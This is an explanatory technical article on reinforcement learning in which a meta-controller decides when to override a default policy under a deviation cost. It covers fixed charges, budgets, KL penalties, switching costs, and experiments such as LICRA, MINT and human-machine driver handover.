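# When to override a default policy: reinforcement learning with a cost for deviating

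## Default, override and cost: how the design works

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, which actions earn the most reward. In the textbook case, the program starts with no idea of what to do and picks every action itself. Many practical systems already have a default way of acting, such as a factory's existing controller, a human driver, a language model before further training, or simply doing nothing. A second way of acting would sometimes do better, and a higher-level rule decides when to let it take over. The designer also attaches a cost to departing from the default. That cost determines how often the system departs, in which situations, and how much reward it gives up by keeping to the default.

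### The basic terms

At each step the learner, or agent, is in some *state* (a description of its situation) and takes an *action*. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, gives the example of a bird looking for food. Its actions include flying to one field or another, and its reward is the worms it finds there.

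In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) defines the goal as a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, so an action that brings no immediate reward can still be the right one. Later rewards usually count for a little less, through a discount factor γ just below 1. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the total an agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given policy. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the expected total if the agent takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. The *advantage* of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average in that state.

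A state's value depends on the policy the agent follows from there. Jensen shows this with a small grid where reaching the goal earns 50 points, falling off a cliff loses 100, and every other step loses 1. The squares beside the cliff have high values under the best policy but low values under a policy of random steps, even when the goal is close, because an agent moving at random often falls off. Whether to put an agent beside the cliff therefore depends on which policy chooses its next step.

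### The four parts

At each step, a *meta-controller* uses the state to select which of two policies chooses the action. The *default policy* acts unless the meta-controller selects the *alternative policy*. Each such selection is an *override*, and the *override rate* is the share of steps on which the alternative acts. The *deviation cost* is the amount the designer subtracts from the reward for leaving the default, and the *task reward* is the reward before that subtraction.

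*Timing is Everything* (Mguni, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) uses a very simple version of the design, in which the default is to do nothing. The alternative policy proposes an action, and the meta-controller receives the proposal and either allows or blocks it. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, a chess study by Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), the default is a human player. A gating function gives the probability of overriding the player in each position, and an override policy supplies the replacement move.

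A default policy can be learned. In *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) trained an agent with a penalty for deviating from a default policy, while the default learned in the same run to imitate the agent. With full access to the state, the default would copy the agent and the penalty would vanish, so they hid part of the state from the default. For example, a default that receives information about a simulated body's joints but not its destination can only learn behavior that is useful for any destination, such as walking. The agent is then penalized only for steering. Fox, Moshkovitz and Tishby (2016) also learned their defaults in *Principled Option Learning in Markov Decision Processes*. From a sample of 30 of the 729 possible journeys between two rooms, their algorithm produced two default policies, each leading to one of the rooms.

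At the other extreme, the default can contain no knowledge. If it gives every action the same probability, a penalty for deviating from it amounts to a bonus for acting randomly, as *Distill Knowledge in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularization* (2023) notes. Mathematically, the default does not have to be old, simple, safe or human.

### The rule for a fixed charge

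Take the simplest deviation cost, a fixed charge c for each override, however large the departure. The meta-controller maximises task reward minus c times the number of overrides. In state s it has two choices. Write Q(s, default) for the expected total if the default acts now, and Q(s, alternative) for the expected total if the alternative acts now, leaving out the charge for the present step. In both cases assume that the meta-controller decides as well as it can from the next step on. Standing back yields Q(s, default). Overriding yields Q(s, alternative) − c. So it should override exactly when

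Q(s, alternative) − Q(s, default) > c.

Mguni and colleagues derive this test for a default of doing nothing, under the name "obstacle condition".

Suppose there are three equally common states, in which the alternative gains 1, 3 and 8 points over the default, and suppose an override in one state has no effect on the others. Over one visit to each state, four different charges give these results:

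| Charge per override | Gains it lets through | Overrides | Total task gain | Task gain minus charges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1, 3 and 8 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 and 8 | 2 | 11 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 10 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trade-off curve of task gain against number of overrides passes through 0, 8, 11 and 12. It rises steeply and then flattens because a meta-controller that follows the threshold rule takes the best opportunities first. With three states, one override gives two-thirds of the available gain and two give 92 percent. The charge determines where on the curve the meta-controller stops, which is where the next override would add less gain than the charge.

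The steps in the curve also show why a charge is hard to set without knowing how the gains are spread. Raising it from 4 to 7 changes nothing, while raising it from 2.9 to 3.1 halves the number of overrides.

The same kind of curve appears in experiments. In *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization* (2017), a learned controller sets the number of computation steps to run on a problem before acting, with a penalty for each step. Training it with different penalties gives a set of points, each pairing an average number of steps with an average task loss. The controller also adjusts the number of steps to the difficulty of each problem.

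### Why the charge changes the value of waiting

In the three-state example, the gain from each override did not depend on the others. Usually, an override changes which states come next, and therefore how many more overrides the system will need. Both Q terms then include the charges for future overrides. The threshold rule still holds, but these charges change the values it compares.

Consider a machine that drifts out of adjustment by one unit per step and loses, at each step, as many points as it has drifted. An override resets the drift to zero. With no charge for overriding, the best plan is to reset at every step. With a charge of 5 points per override, the average loss per step, including charges, is 3 points when resetting every second step, 2.67 every third step and 2.75 every fourth. The best plan is therefore to reset whenever the drift reaches 3. That reset saves only 3 points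 on the current step, less than the charge, but it also lowers the losses on later steps. A meta-controller that compared the charge with only the current step's saving would wait until the drift passed 5, and would lose 3.33 points per step on average.

Who acts after the override also matters, as in Jensen's cliff example, and the chess study provides good evidence of this. The chess engine Stockfish recommends the move that is best if perfect play follows. Narayanan and colleagues trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players of a given rating move and how their games end. Their "Valuemax" rule recommends the move with the best expected result if a human of that rating plays on. With a single override per game, Valuemax beat Stockfish in simulation at every rating they tested, by more than 2 percent for weak players (rated 800) and by about 0.3 percent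 for strong ones (rated 2400).

The calculation becomes less accurate when there are many overrides per game, because the assistant then makes more of the later moves, while the model predicts only the human's play. The correct value would be that of the mixture of human and assistant, but the mixture depends on the override rule, which is what the calculation is supposed to find. Narayanan and colleagues use the human-only value as an approximation and expect it to hold when overrides are rare. In their simulations, Valuemax stayed ahead of Stockfish up to an override rate of about 50 percent for players rated 800, but only up to about 5 percent for players rated 2400. Above those rates, Stockfish did better.

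They also tested single overrides on 20 people over 600 games. Valuemax won significantly more than Stockfish's moves or the human baseline for players rated below 2000, but did no better than Stockfish for the top players. The researchers chose positions where their model predicted an improvement of at least 20 percent, so the trial confirms that such positions exist but does not measure how much the method would add in an ordinary game.

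### A charge or a budget

A designer can cap overrides instead of charging for them. In the example above, an *override budget* of one override per three states goes to the state with a gain of 8. Any charge between 3 and 8 has the same result. A budget of two matches any charge between 1 and 3. If the budget is not a whole number, the meta-controller has to randomise. With one and a half overrides per three states, it would override every time the gain is 8 and half of the times the gain is 3, for a total gain of 9.5. The gating function in the chess study is a probability, so it allows this kind of randomising.

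The equivalence between a limit and a penalty is standard in constrained optimisation. A limit on a quantity can be replaced by a penalty on it, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, and with the right weight the limit holds without being enforced separately. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) uses this in a system that penalises switching between learned behaviours. It begins with a limit on the total cost of switching and converts it into a penalty, because the constrained problem takes a lot of computation to solve and does not suit learning methods that have no model of the environment. Fox and colleagues point out that one can either limit the departure from the default and do the task as well as possible, or set a required level of performance and depart as little as possible.

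The charge and the budget look more alike in the algebra than they are in use. If the task changes and all the gains double, to 2, 6 and 16, a charge of 5 produces two overrides instead of one, while a budget of one still produces one. A designer who knows what an override costs will prefer the charge, but the budget is the natural choice when overrides depend on a person who can answer only so many calls an hour.

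A hard cap on overrides in each run, unlike a cap on the average, acts like a charge that changes from step to step. Suppose a run has three steps, each brings one of the three states at random, and the meta-controller may override once. On the last step, it should use the override whatever the state. On the second step, keeping the override is worth 4, the average of the three gains, so only a gain of 8 justifies using it. On the first step, keeping it is worth 5.33. The equivalent charge therefore starts at 5.33, then falls to 4 and then to 0. The expected gain is 6.22 under the cap and 8 under a constant charge of 5. Both average one override per run, but the constant charge allows two or three in runs with several good chances and none in runs without any, while the cap gives up some expected gain to guarantee that no run exceeds one.

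The right threshold depends on how much of the budget remains, so the meta-controller needs that amount as an input. Mguni and colleagues add it to the state as a variable that drops by one with each action, and they impose a large penalty if it falls below zero. Ordinary learning methods then apply unchanged.

### A cost that grows with the departure

A fixed charge treats an override as all or nothing. The other common deviation cost is the *KL penalty*. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. If the default gives action a the probability π₀(a) and the new policy gives it π(a), the divergence is

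KL = Σ π(a) log[π(a) / π₀(a)],

with the sum running over all actions. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The agent now chooses its probabilities to maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution takes three lines, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives it in this form. Add a multiplier μ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

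Q(a) − λ(log[π(a) / π₀(a)] + 1) + μ = 0.

Rearrange, and collect everything that does not depend on the action into a constant:

log π(a) = log π₀(a) + Q(a)/λ + constant.

Then take exponentials:

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/λ).

Each action's new probability is proportional to its probability under the default policy times a factor that grows with the action's value. This shifts the default towards better actions.

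The same formula holds over many steps, provided Q includes later penalties as well as later rewards. Values are computed backwards from the last step, and each state's value is λ times the logarithm of the average of exp(Q/λ) under the default policy. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) sets out this recursion, and *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same backward argument to derive the same exponential policy at each step. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, whose version also underlies the "linear reinforcement learning" models of human habit. The paper adds that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered the result.

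Suppose the default gives some action a probability of 0.1, and the action is worth 3 points more than every other action. At λ = 1 the factor is e³, about 20.1. The action's weight is then 0.1 × 20.1 = 2.01, and the other actions' weights total 0.9, so its new probability is 2.01/2.91, or about 0.69. At λ = 2 the factor is e^1.5, about 4.5, and the new probability is about 0.33. At λ = 10 the new probability is about 0.13, only slightly above the default's 0.1.

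The agent stops at a probability of 0.69, even though the action is clearly better, because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the expected value. At 0.69, the expected value rises by 1.77 points and the penalty is 1.0, which leaves a net gain of 0.77. Choosing the action with certainty would raise the expected value by 2.7 points, but the penalty would be log 10, about 2.3, which leaves only 0.4.

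### Rare and complete, or frequent and partial

A fixed charge on the same choice leads to a very different outcome. The alternative policy would always take the good action, for a gain of 2.7 over the default. If the charge is below 2.7, the meta-controller overrides the default and the probability of the good action jumps from 0.1 to 1, but if the charge is above 2.7, the probability stays at 0.1.

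The difference comes from how the two costs behave near the default. A fixed cost is the same for every departure, so the agent overrides only when the improvement exceeds that cost, and then has no reason to limit how far it departs. Under a KL penalty, shifting a small amount of probability, ε, towards a better action raises the expected value in proportion to ε but the divergence only in proportion to ε², so a small enough shift is always worthwhile. A KL-penalised agent therefore departs a little from its default wherever the default's possible actions differ in value, and departs a lot in few places. An override rate that counts discrete takeovers is not meaningful for such an agent, so the average divergence has to be used instead.

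Under a fixed charge, each override is a separate event that an operator can log, count and review. A KL-penalised policy has no separate overrides to log, because it draws every action from slightly altered probabilities. The KL penalty also rules out any action to which the default gives zero probability, however valuable, because the divergence would be infinite. A deterministic default therefore leaves a KL-penalised agent no freedom, while a meta-controller with a fixed charge can still override it. Mguni and colleagues also allow a mixed cost, with a fixed part and a part that depends on the action, so that any action incurs a cost and a more forceful one incurs a higher cost.

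### How the design differs from options

Hierarchical reinforcement learning, which builds long behaviours out of reusable shorter ones, has a similar structure. Its usual building block is the *option*. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) defines an option as a policy, a set of states in which it may start, and a function that gives its probability of stopping in each state. In the standard scheme, a high-level policy picks an option, the option runs until it stops, and the high-level policy picks again.

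A default and an alternative differ from two ordinary options because the default acts when nobody intervenes, and no option has that role. The timing also differs, since the high-level policy in the standard scheme chooses only when an option ends, whereas Mguni and colleagues stress that their meta-controller decides at every step. The aims are different too. Klissarov and colleagues list better exploration, easier assignment of credit for results, and transfer of skills between tasks as the main benefits of a hierarchy, but not restraint.

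Research on options introduced costs for a different reason, to keep options from becoming too short. Options that learn from task reward alone tend to shrink until they last a single step, which makes the hierarchy useless. Harb and colleagues therefore impose a cost η on each switch. Their equations add η to the current option's advantage, so the system keeps that option unless a new choice is better by more than η. This is the same threshold rule, applied to a *switching cost*. A cost of 2 per overridden step totals 20 over a ten-step takeover, while a switching cost of 2 totals 4, because the system switches once at the start and once at the end.

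A switching cost is also hard to set. If it is fixed, it fails to curb switching when too low and blocks adaptation when too high. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) replaces the fixed cost with one that varies by state. This cost is the gap in value between the current option and the best alternative, or zero if an alternative is at least as good. In a simulated pinball task in which the target moved partway through, the system succeeded in 52 percent of the first ten episodes, against 18 percent with a fixed cost. The paper also shows that a system cannot find the right cost by maximising its reward after costs. Any cost lowers that reward, so the system would always choose zero unless some outside standard set the cost.

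### Reasons for charging

Often the cost already exists in the task. Mguni and colleagues mention transaction fees in finance, fuel, and the wear that repeated action causes in machinery. Harb and colleagues justify their switching cost partly by the computing time needed to decide what to do next. When the default is a person, Narayanan and colleagues cite the mental load of interruptions and the loss of autonomy, which are real costs but have no obvious value in units of reward.

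In other systems the cost is a precaution. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) notes that designers penalise departures from a base policy to enforce safety, or when the agent must learn from a fixed set of past data. The base policy's behaviour is known from past use, while a new policy may fail in states that nobody has tried. The designer may also distrust the reward itself. If the reward leaves out something important, an agent that pursues it freely may find actions that score well but do harm. A penalty for leaving the default limits how far the agent can move towards such actions.

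Errors in the estimates are another reason to impose a cost for overriding, and Harb and colleagues interpret their margin η partly as protection against such errors. Suppose the alternative is actually no better than the default, but the estimate of its gain is randomly one point too high or too low. Without a cost, the meta-controller overrides half the time and gains nothing, and any cost above one point prevents these overrides.

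How to judge a system's results depends on the kind of cost it has. Fuel and fees are real losses, so an evaluation should subtract them from performance. A safety penalty only serves to shape behaviour, so the evaluation should measure task reward and harm avoided without subtracting the penalty.

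## Acting only when it pays: a default of doing nothing

Doing nothing is the simplest default because nobody has to build it, train it or predict what it will do. Mguni and colleagues designed LICRA (Learnable Impulse Control Reinforcement Algorithm) for tasks with this default, where every action has a minimum cost.

### Impulse control

LICRA takes its structure from *impulse control*, a branch of control theory in which a system runs by itself between interventions and the controller chooses when to intervene and how strongly. Economists use such models when any change has a fixed cost. A restaurant that has to reprint its menu to change a price will wait until the price is far from where it should be, and these "menu costs" help explain why prices adjust slowly. An investor who pays a fee per trade likewise waits between trades, letting the portfolio drift from its ideal mix.

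LICRA describes the problem as a choice at every step between acting and waiting. *Primal-dual programs for the constrained optimal impulse control* (2025) describes the same problem as a choice, after each action, of how long to wait before the next one. Each decision in that paper consists of a waiting time and an intervention, and its cost combines the losses while the system runs alone with the cost of the intervention.

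Classical impulse control starts from known equations for how the system moves. Reinforcement learning doesn't need them because the decision-maker learns from interacting with the environment, as *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains. Finance remains a common application. *RAmmStein* (2026) uses a form of deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of actions from experience, to decide when an investor who supplies funds to an automated exchange should rebalance their position.

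### How LICRA decides

LICRA trains two policies together. The acting policy is the alternative policy, and the switching policy is the meta-controller. Each step runs as follows:

1. The acting policy proposes an action, and the switching policy accepts or declines it.
2. If the switching policy accepts, the environment receives the action, and LICRA records the reward minus the cost. If it declines, the environment receives the null action, and LICRA records the reward alone.
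3. After a batch of steps, a standard learning algorithm updates both policies. The acting policy learns only from the steps on which its proposals went through.

The paper describes the switching policy as observing the proposal before it decides. In the published pseudocode, however, the decision depends only on the state, so the policy selects states that are good for acting, whatever the proposal. If the switching policy declines too often in some state early in training, the acting policy gets little practice there, and its proposals may never become good enough to accept.

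The theory behind this uses an *intervention operator*, written M. For any estimate V of the value of each state, it gives the value of acting now, paying and continuing:

MV(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) − c(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

Here R is the task reward, c the cost of the action, γ the discount factor and E[V(s′)] the expected value of the next state. The best achievable value is the larger of this and the value of waiting:

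V(s) = max { MV(s), R(s, 0) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where 0 is the null action and s′ is now the state that follows it. The right-hand side, applied to any estimate V, is the *Bellman operator* for the problem. Since the agent may always act, V can never fall below MV, which therefore works as a floor, or obstacle, under it. The *obstacle condition* states that the agent should act where V has come down to that floor, V(s) = MV(s), and wait where V is above it. This is the threshold rule for a fixed charge, with the charge already inside MV.

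Mguni and colleagues checked the calculation on a six-by-six grid. The agent starts at (0, 0), earns a reward at (5, 5) and loses 1 point for any move it makes. A wind in the starting corner also blows it one square diagonally per step. The best plan is to wait two steps while the wind carries it to (2, 2), then jump once to the goal. Suppose the goal is worth 10 points, γ is 0.99 and no single jump reaches the goal from further back. Jumping from (2, 2) is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so waiting at the start is worth 0.99² × 9, or 8.82. Moving immediately saves a step but requires a second jump, so it is worth only −1 + 0.99 × 9, or 7.91.

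### What the theorems assume

Each application of the Bellman operator shrinks the distance between any two value estimates by at least a factor of γ. Any starting estimate therefore converges to the optimal value as the operator is applied repeatedly.

A second theorem covers a version of Q-learning that stores a separate value for each pair of state and action. It converges to the optimal values with probability 1 if the environment's long-run behaviour is stable, rewards do not grow too fast, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The learning-rate condition also requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state.

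A third theorem covers learners that estimate values as weighted sums of fixed features. The learner still converges, but its error can be up to 1/√(1 − γ²) times that of the best possible weighted sum. At the discount factor used in the experiments, γ = 0.99, this is about 7 times. None of these results covers the neural networks that LICRA uses in its main experiments, so the evidence that it works with them is empirical.

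### A limited number of actions

When there is a hard cap on the number of actions, LICRA includes the number remaining, z, in the state. The convergence results above also hold for this enlarged problem. The same method handles budgets of fuel or money if z falls by the amount spent.

If z falls below zero, the learner receives a penalty of −Δ instead of the reward. Because z never recovers, a single action over the limit incurs this penalty at every later step, for a discounted total of about 100Δ over a long run with a discount factor of 0.99. The designer has to choose Δ large enough to discourage overspending, and a learner that has not yet discovered the penalty can still overspend.

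*Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (Mguni, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removes that weakness in a successor system called MINT. MINT also keeps the remaining budget in the state, but blocks any action that would exceed it, so the agent cannot overspend even during training. At least one choice is always available because doing nothing uses no budget.

### The experiments

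Mguni and colleagues compared LICRA with two standard learning algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and SAC (soft actor-critic), and with methods built for constraints, such as constrained policy optimisation (CPO). They tested two versions of LICRA, one that trains both policies with PPO and one that trains the switching policy with SAC and the acting policy with PPO.

The first task is a portfolio problem named after the economist Robert Merton. At each of 75 steps, the agent can move 10 percent of its risky holding into a safe asset, move 10 percent of its safe holding into the risky one, or do nothing. Each move costs 1. The reward comes at the end and is twice the square root of final wealth. LICRA scored 26.40 and PPO scored 19.60. LICRA's results also varied less between training runs with different random seeds.

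In the highway task, a simulated car must maintain a reasonable speed without hitting other cars. Accelerating or braking by an amount a, between −1 and 1, incurs a penalty of K + a², where K is fixed. LICRA scored 2.63, compared with 0.24 for the baseline.

In the third task, Lunar Lander, the agent must set a spacecraft down softly between two flags. It loses 5 points each time it fires an engine, earns 100 for a good landing and loses 100 for a crash. The version of LICRA with a SAC switching policy scored 98.03, against 61.20 for SAC alone. It also learned fastest and scored highest when the researchers raised the engine penalty to 10 or 20, added a part proportional to the action, or made the penalty depend on the distance to the landing pad.

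In a further highway test, the car had a limited fuel tank and incurred a large penalty for running out of fuel. Most baselines learned nothing, probably because random exploration soon emptied the tank, while LICRA could explore by coasting. CPO matched LICRA in some training runs but was slower and less reliable.

#### Which actions survive a higher charge

To test where LICRA acts, the researchers put the car on a single lane where it slows down unless it accelerates. The lane has three zones, each with a different penalty for driving too slowly. As the fixed charge K rose, LICRA let the car go slowly through the zones with smaller penalties but kept accelerating for the zone with the largest, as the threshold rule predicts.

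Another test varied how much of a 500-unit lane counted as the right place to stop. LICRA's lead over PPO was large when the target was 50 units long and shrank as the target grew, which fits the idea that a separate switching policy helps most when few states require action. But some of the lead remained when the target covered the whole lane, and in Lunar Lander with no charge, the SAC version still learned fastest and scored highest. Part of LICRA's advantage must therefore come from something other than avoiding costs. One possible source is its combination of SAC and PPO, since each baseline used only one of these algorithms.

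### What the baselines paid

The size of these gains depends on whether the competing algorithms could also do nothing without incurring a cost. The paper is inconsistent on this point. Its formal definition assigns a cost only to actions other than the null action, but its experimental section says that the null action in the baselines' action set also has a cost. The descriptions of the individual tasks differ again.

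In Lunar Lander, doing nothing has no cost for any algorithm, according to both the main text and the appendix, so this is the fairest of the three comparisons. The 37-point gap could come from a difference of about seven engine firings or from a difference of 18 percentage points in the share of good landings, and a score after costs cannot separate the two.

The highway comparison is much less fair. Mguni and colleagues write that all the algorithms faced a guaranteed cost at every step, and suggest that LICRA did well because it could use the null action more easily. The formula K + a² does include K even when a is zero, but LICRA incurs no cost when its switching policy chooses not to act. Exempting zero would hardly help the baselines, because an algorithm that samples acceleration from a continuous range almost never gets exactly zero. Much of the gap between 2.63 and 0.24 may therefore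 come from LICRA's access to a zero-cost action, and a baseline with an explicit "coast" action could close some of it.

In the portfolio task, the scores suggest that PPO may have paid a fee at every step, if fees come out of the investor's wealth. In that case, a score of 26.40 corresponds to a final wealth of about 174, and 19.60 to about 96. The difference of 78 is close to 75, the total fee for paying at every step. PPO may have traded constantly, or the experiment may have charged it even when it didn't trade. If fees are instead subtracted from the final score, the gap of 6.8 equals only about seven fees, and it is implausible that PPO was charged at every step.

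Either way, avoiding trades matters far more in this task than investing well. Without fees, an investor with this reward would keep about 8 percent of wealth in the risky asset. Over 75 steps, that is worth only about 0.1 percent more than holding none. On a wealth of 174, the gain is about 0.2, which is less than one fee, so an investor who starts entirely in the safe asset should never trade.

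MINT chooses between doing nothing, an intervention with an immediate effect (such as fast-acting insulin) and one with a lasting effect (such as slow-acting insulin). Unlike LICRA's experiments, MINT's include a comparison with a single "flat" policy that receives the same information about remaining budgets and lasting effects. Doing nothing uses no budget for either. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, MINT kept blood glucose in the target range 90.9 percent of the time, against 64.7 percent for the flat policy. MINT had the best average result on two of three benchmarks.

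Its lead in total reward appeared at every budget tight enough to restrict the agent and disappeared when interventions were unlimited. This pattern is suggestive, since no difference at any single budget is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The pattern supports a narrower claim than LICRA's results do, namely that deciding separately when to act helps when actions are scarce. The tie without limits also makes LICRA's lead in the version of Lunar Lander with no cost for acting look more like an effect of the particular algorithms.

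### Waiting without setting a price

Some theoretical work supports treating timing separately from the choice of action. In *Timing as an Action*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied agents that choose both an action and the time of their next observation, as a doctor chooses a treatment and a follow-up date. Separating the two choices has statistical advantages over treating each combination as a single composite action. *A Two-fold Randomization Framework for Impulse Control Problems* (2025) also separates timing, using one parameter for how randomly the learner times its interventions and another for how randomly it chooses their size.

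All these methods need a cost or a budget. In *Let it Cook*, Watson, Krishna and colleagues (2026) avoid setting either by ranking the agent's goals. The agent maximises task reward first, and chooses the policy with fewer decisions only when rewards are tied. It can commit to waiting for several steps, during which it neither observes nor computes anything. Each decision to wait counts as a decision, so one long wait is better than several short ones that earn the same reward.

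The algorithm keeps two estimates for each choice, one of future task reward and one of the number of future decisions. Among the choices whose estimated reward is within a small tolerance of the best, it picks the one estimated to lead to the fewest decisions. The tolerance is needed because the estimates are noisy, so exact ties would rarely occur. In a cooking game, the agent puts onions in a pot and then waits while the soup cooks. In some tasks the agent waited more than half the time with no loss of performance. The results were nearly the same as those of a weighted cost, but this method doesn't require searching for a suitable weight in each new task.

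Two conditions help explain this success. The agent could see how long the soup or coffee still needed, so it could safely stop looking. Most of the tasks also had stretches where acting would achieve nothing. Mountain Car, in which a car rocks back and forth to build momentum, has no such stretches, and even a little waiting slows it down.

Ranking the goals has nearly the same effect as a charge just above zero. It removes actions that achieve nothing but keeps every action with a real benefit, however small. This suits an agent that only needs to save attention, but not an investor, who should decline a trade that gains 50 cents but costs a dollar in fees.

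In *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an assistant that can interrupt people stays silent by default. It speaks or acts only if the value of its best option, minus a penalty for each limited resource it uses, is strictly greater than the value of staying silent. It cannot select an action that requires consent until the person agrees, whatever the action's estimated value.

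## Switching between a machine driver and a human driver

LICRA can choose to do nothing without penalty, but a car on the road needs a driver at every moment, so the choice in a partly automated car is between two drivers. *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (Balazadeh, De and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that learns when to pass control between a machine and a person. Only the switching policy, or meta-controller, learns, while both drivers' policies stay fixed. A first version, *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (2020), started with the easier case in which the designer already knows the human's policy.

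Neither driver is formally the default, but the costs can make one of them the default in effect. Machine control has no cost in any of the driving experiments. When human control has a cost, the machine drives unless the human would do sufficiently better, so the machine acts as the default policy and the human as the alternative.

### What a handover costs

Over a run of L steps, the total cost is

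Σ [c_e(s_t, a_t) + c_c(d_t) + c_x(d_t, d_{t−1})],

where d_t is the driver at step t. The first part, c_e, is the environment cost, such as the damage from hitting an obstacle. The second, c_c, is the cost of giving that driver control for one step, which for a person represents workload. The third, c_x, is the switching cost. Balazadeh and colleagues include it because each handover puts an extra mental load on the person. If two patterns of control give equal results with the same amount of human driving, they want the one with fewer switches.

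The state must include the previous driver because switching drivers has a cost. Suppose the human would steer slightly better than the machine on the stretch ahead. If the human is already driving, continuing costs only c_c, but if the machine is driving, the handover also costs c_x. The right decision can therefore depend on who was driving, even when the road is the same.

The usual threshold rule therefore applies in both directions. Control should pass to the other driver only if switching lowers the expected total cost, excluding the charge for this switch, by more than that charge.

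Suppose that in heavy traffic the human saves 2 points per step, human control costs 0.5 per step and each switch costs 2. A handover and return then gains 1.5 points per step and costs 4 points in switches. Over two steps it loses 1 point and over three it gains 0.5, so it pays only from three steps on. (If the run ends while the human is driving, there is no return to pay for, and two steps are enough.)

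Now suppose the traffic clears for a while between two long heavy stretches, and both drivers do equally well on the clear road. Leaving the human in control costs 0.5 per step, while returning control and then calling the human back costs 4. The human should therefore keep driving through any gap shorter than eight steps. The two charges affect these lengths differently:

| Human control, per step | Each switch | Shortest handover that pays | Longest gap the human should drive through |
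| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 step | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 steps | 7 steps |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 steps | 15 steps |
| 1 | 2 | 5 steps | 3 steps |

The switching cost and the cost of human control both rule out short handovers to the human. After a handover, a higher switching cost keeps the human in control for longer, while a higher cost of human control returns the car to the machine sooner.

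### Two layers in each step

The standard model for such problems is the *Markov decision process*, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the action were the choice of driver, the learner would estimate how likely each next state is under each driver, which would mix the driver's habits with the behavior of the road. If the machine steered left and ended up on grass, the learner would learn about the machine but not about what happens when the human steers left in the same place.

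Balazadeh and colleagues avoid this with a *2-layer Markov decision process*, which divides each step in two:

1. In the switching layer, the meta-controller sees the state s and the previous driver d, and chooses a driver d′ at a cost of c_c(d′) + c_x(d′, d). That driver takes action a with probability p_{d′}(a | s).
2. In the action layer, the environment charges c_e(s, a) and produces the next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The next decision starts from s′ and d′.

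If all these probabilities were known, the best switching policy would follow from a calculation that runs backwards from the last step:

v_t(s, d) = min over d′ of { c_c(d′) + c_x(d′, d) + Σ_a p_{d′}(a | s) [c_e(s, a) + Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) v_{t+1}(s′, d′)] }.

In practice the learner has to estimate the probabilities of each driver's actions and of the environment's transitions. The algorithm, UCRL2-MC, counts how often each driver takes each action in each state, and how often each action leads to each next state. It builds a *confidence set* around each estimate, a range of probabilities still plausible given the data. The drivers and the environment have separate sets, and the width of each set shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations.

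Before each run, the algorithm does the backward calculation with the most favourable probabilities in every set. It moves as much probability as the set allows from the outcomes with the highest future cost to the outcome with the lowest. A driver with little data in some state therefore has a low estimated cost there, so the algorithm selects that driver. The run then adds data, which shrinks the sets.

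This optimism makes the algorithm explore efficiently, but on a real road the algorithm would give a driver control in some situations because nobody yet knows how badly that driver handles them.

### One team or many

*Regret* is the extra cost a learner accumulates compared with the best possible switching policy. Balazadeh and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret of UCRL2-MC grows no faster than about the square root of the number of steps, so the average regret per step tends to zero.

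UCRL2, the general-purpose algorithm on which theirs builds, has the same guarantee. For a single team, its bound is often the better of the two. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and assuming fewer drivers than states, the bounds are

- L|S|√(|D|T) for UCRL2,
- L|S|√(|A|T) for UCRL2-MC,

where |S|, |D| and |A| are the numbers of states, drivers and actions. With two drivers and three actions, the bound for UCRL2-MC is about 22 percent higher. Separating the layers obliges the learner to estimate what follows each of three actions in every state, instead of what follows each of two drivers.

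UCRL2-MC has the advantage when there are many teams, such as a manufacturer's cars, each with its own human driver. The drivers differ but the roads behave alike, so UCRL2-MC can pool all the data about the environment and keep separate estimates only for the drivers. UCRL2 can't pool data this way because its estimates combine the driver and the environment. For N teams, UCRL2's bound grows in proportion to N, while the main term of UCRL2-MC's bound grows only with √N. A smaller term, for learning the individual drivers, still grows with N. With ten teams and the roughly 1,875 states of the driving simulation, UCRL2-MC's bound is a little over 40 percent of UCRL2's, again ignoring constants and logarithms. These bounds are upper limits, not predictions, so experiments are needed to compare how the algorithms actually perform.

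### The simulated road

The simulated road has three lanes, and each run lasts ten steps. The car always moves forward, and its driver steers left, right or straight on. Each cell of the road is clear, grass, stone or another car, with costs of 0, 2, 4 and 10 respectively. Cars occupy a fifth of the cells in heavy traffic, a tenth in light traffic and none on an empty road. The meta-controller's inputs are the traffic level, the current cell and the three cells the car can reach next.

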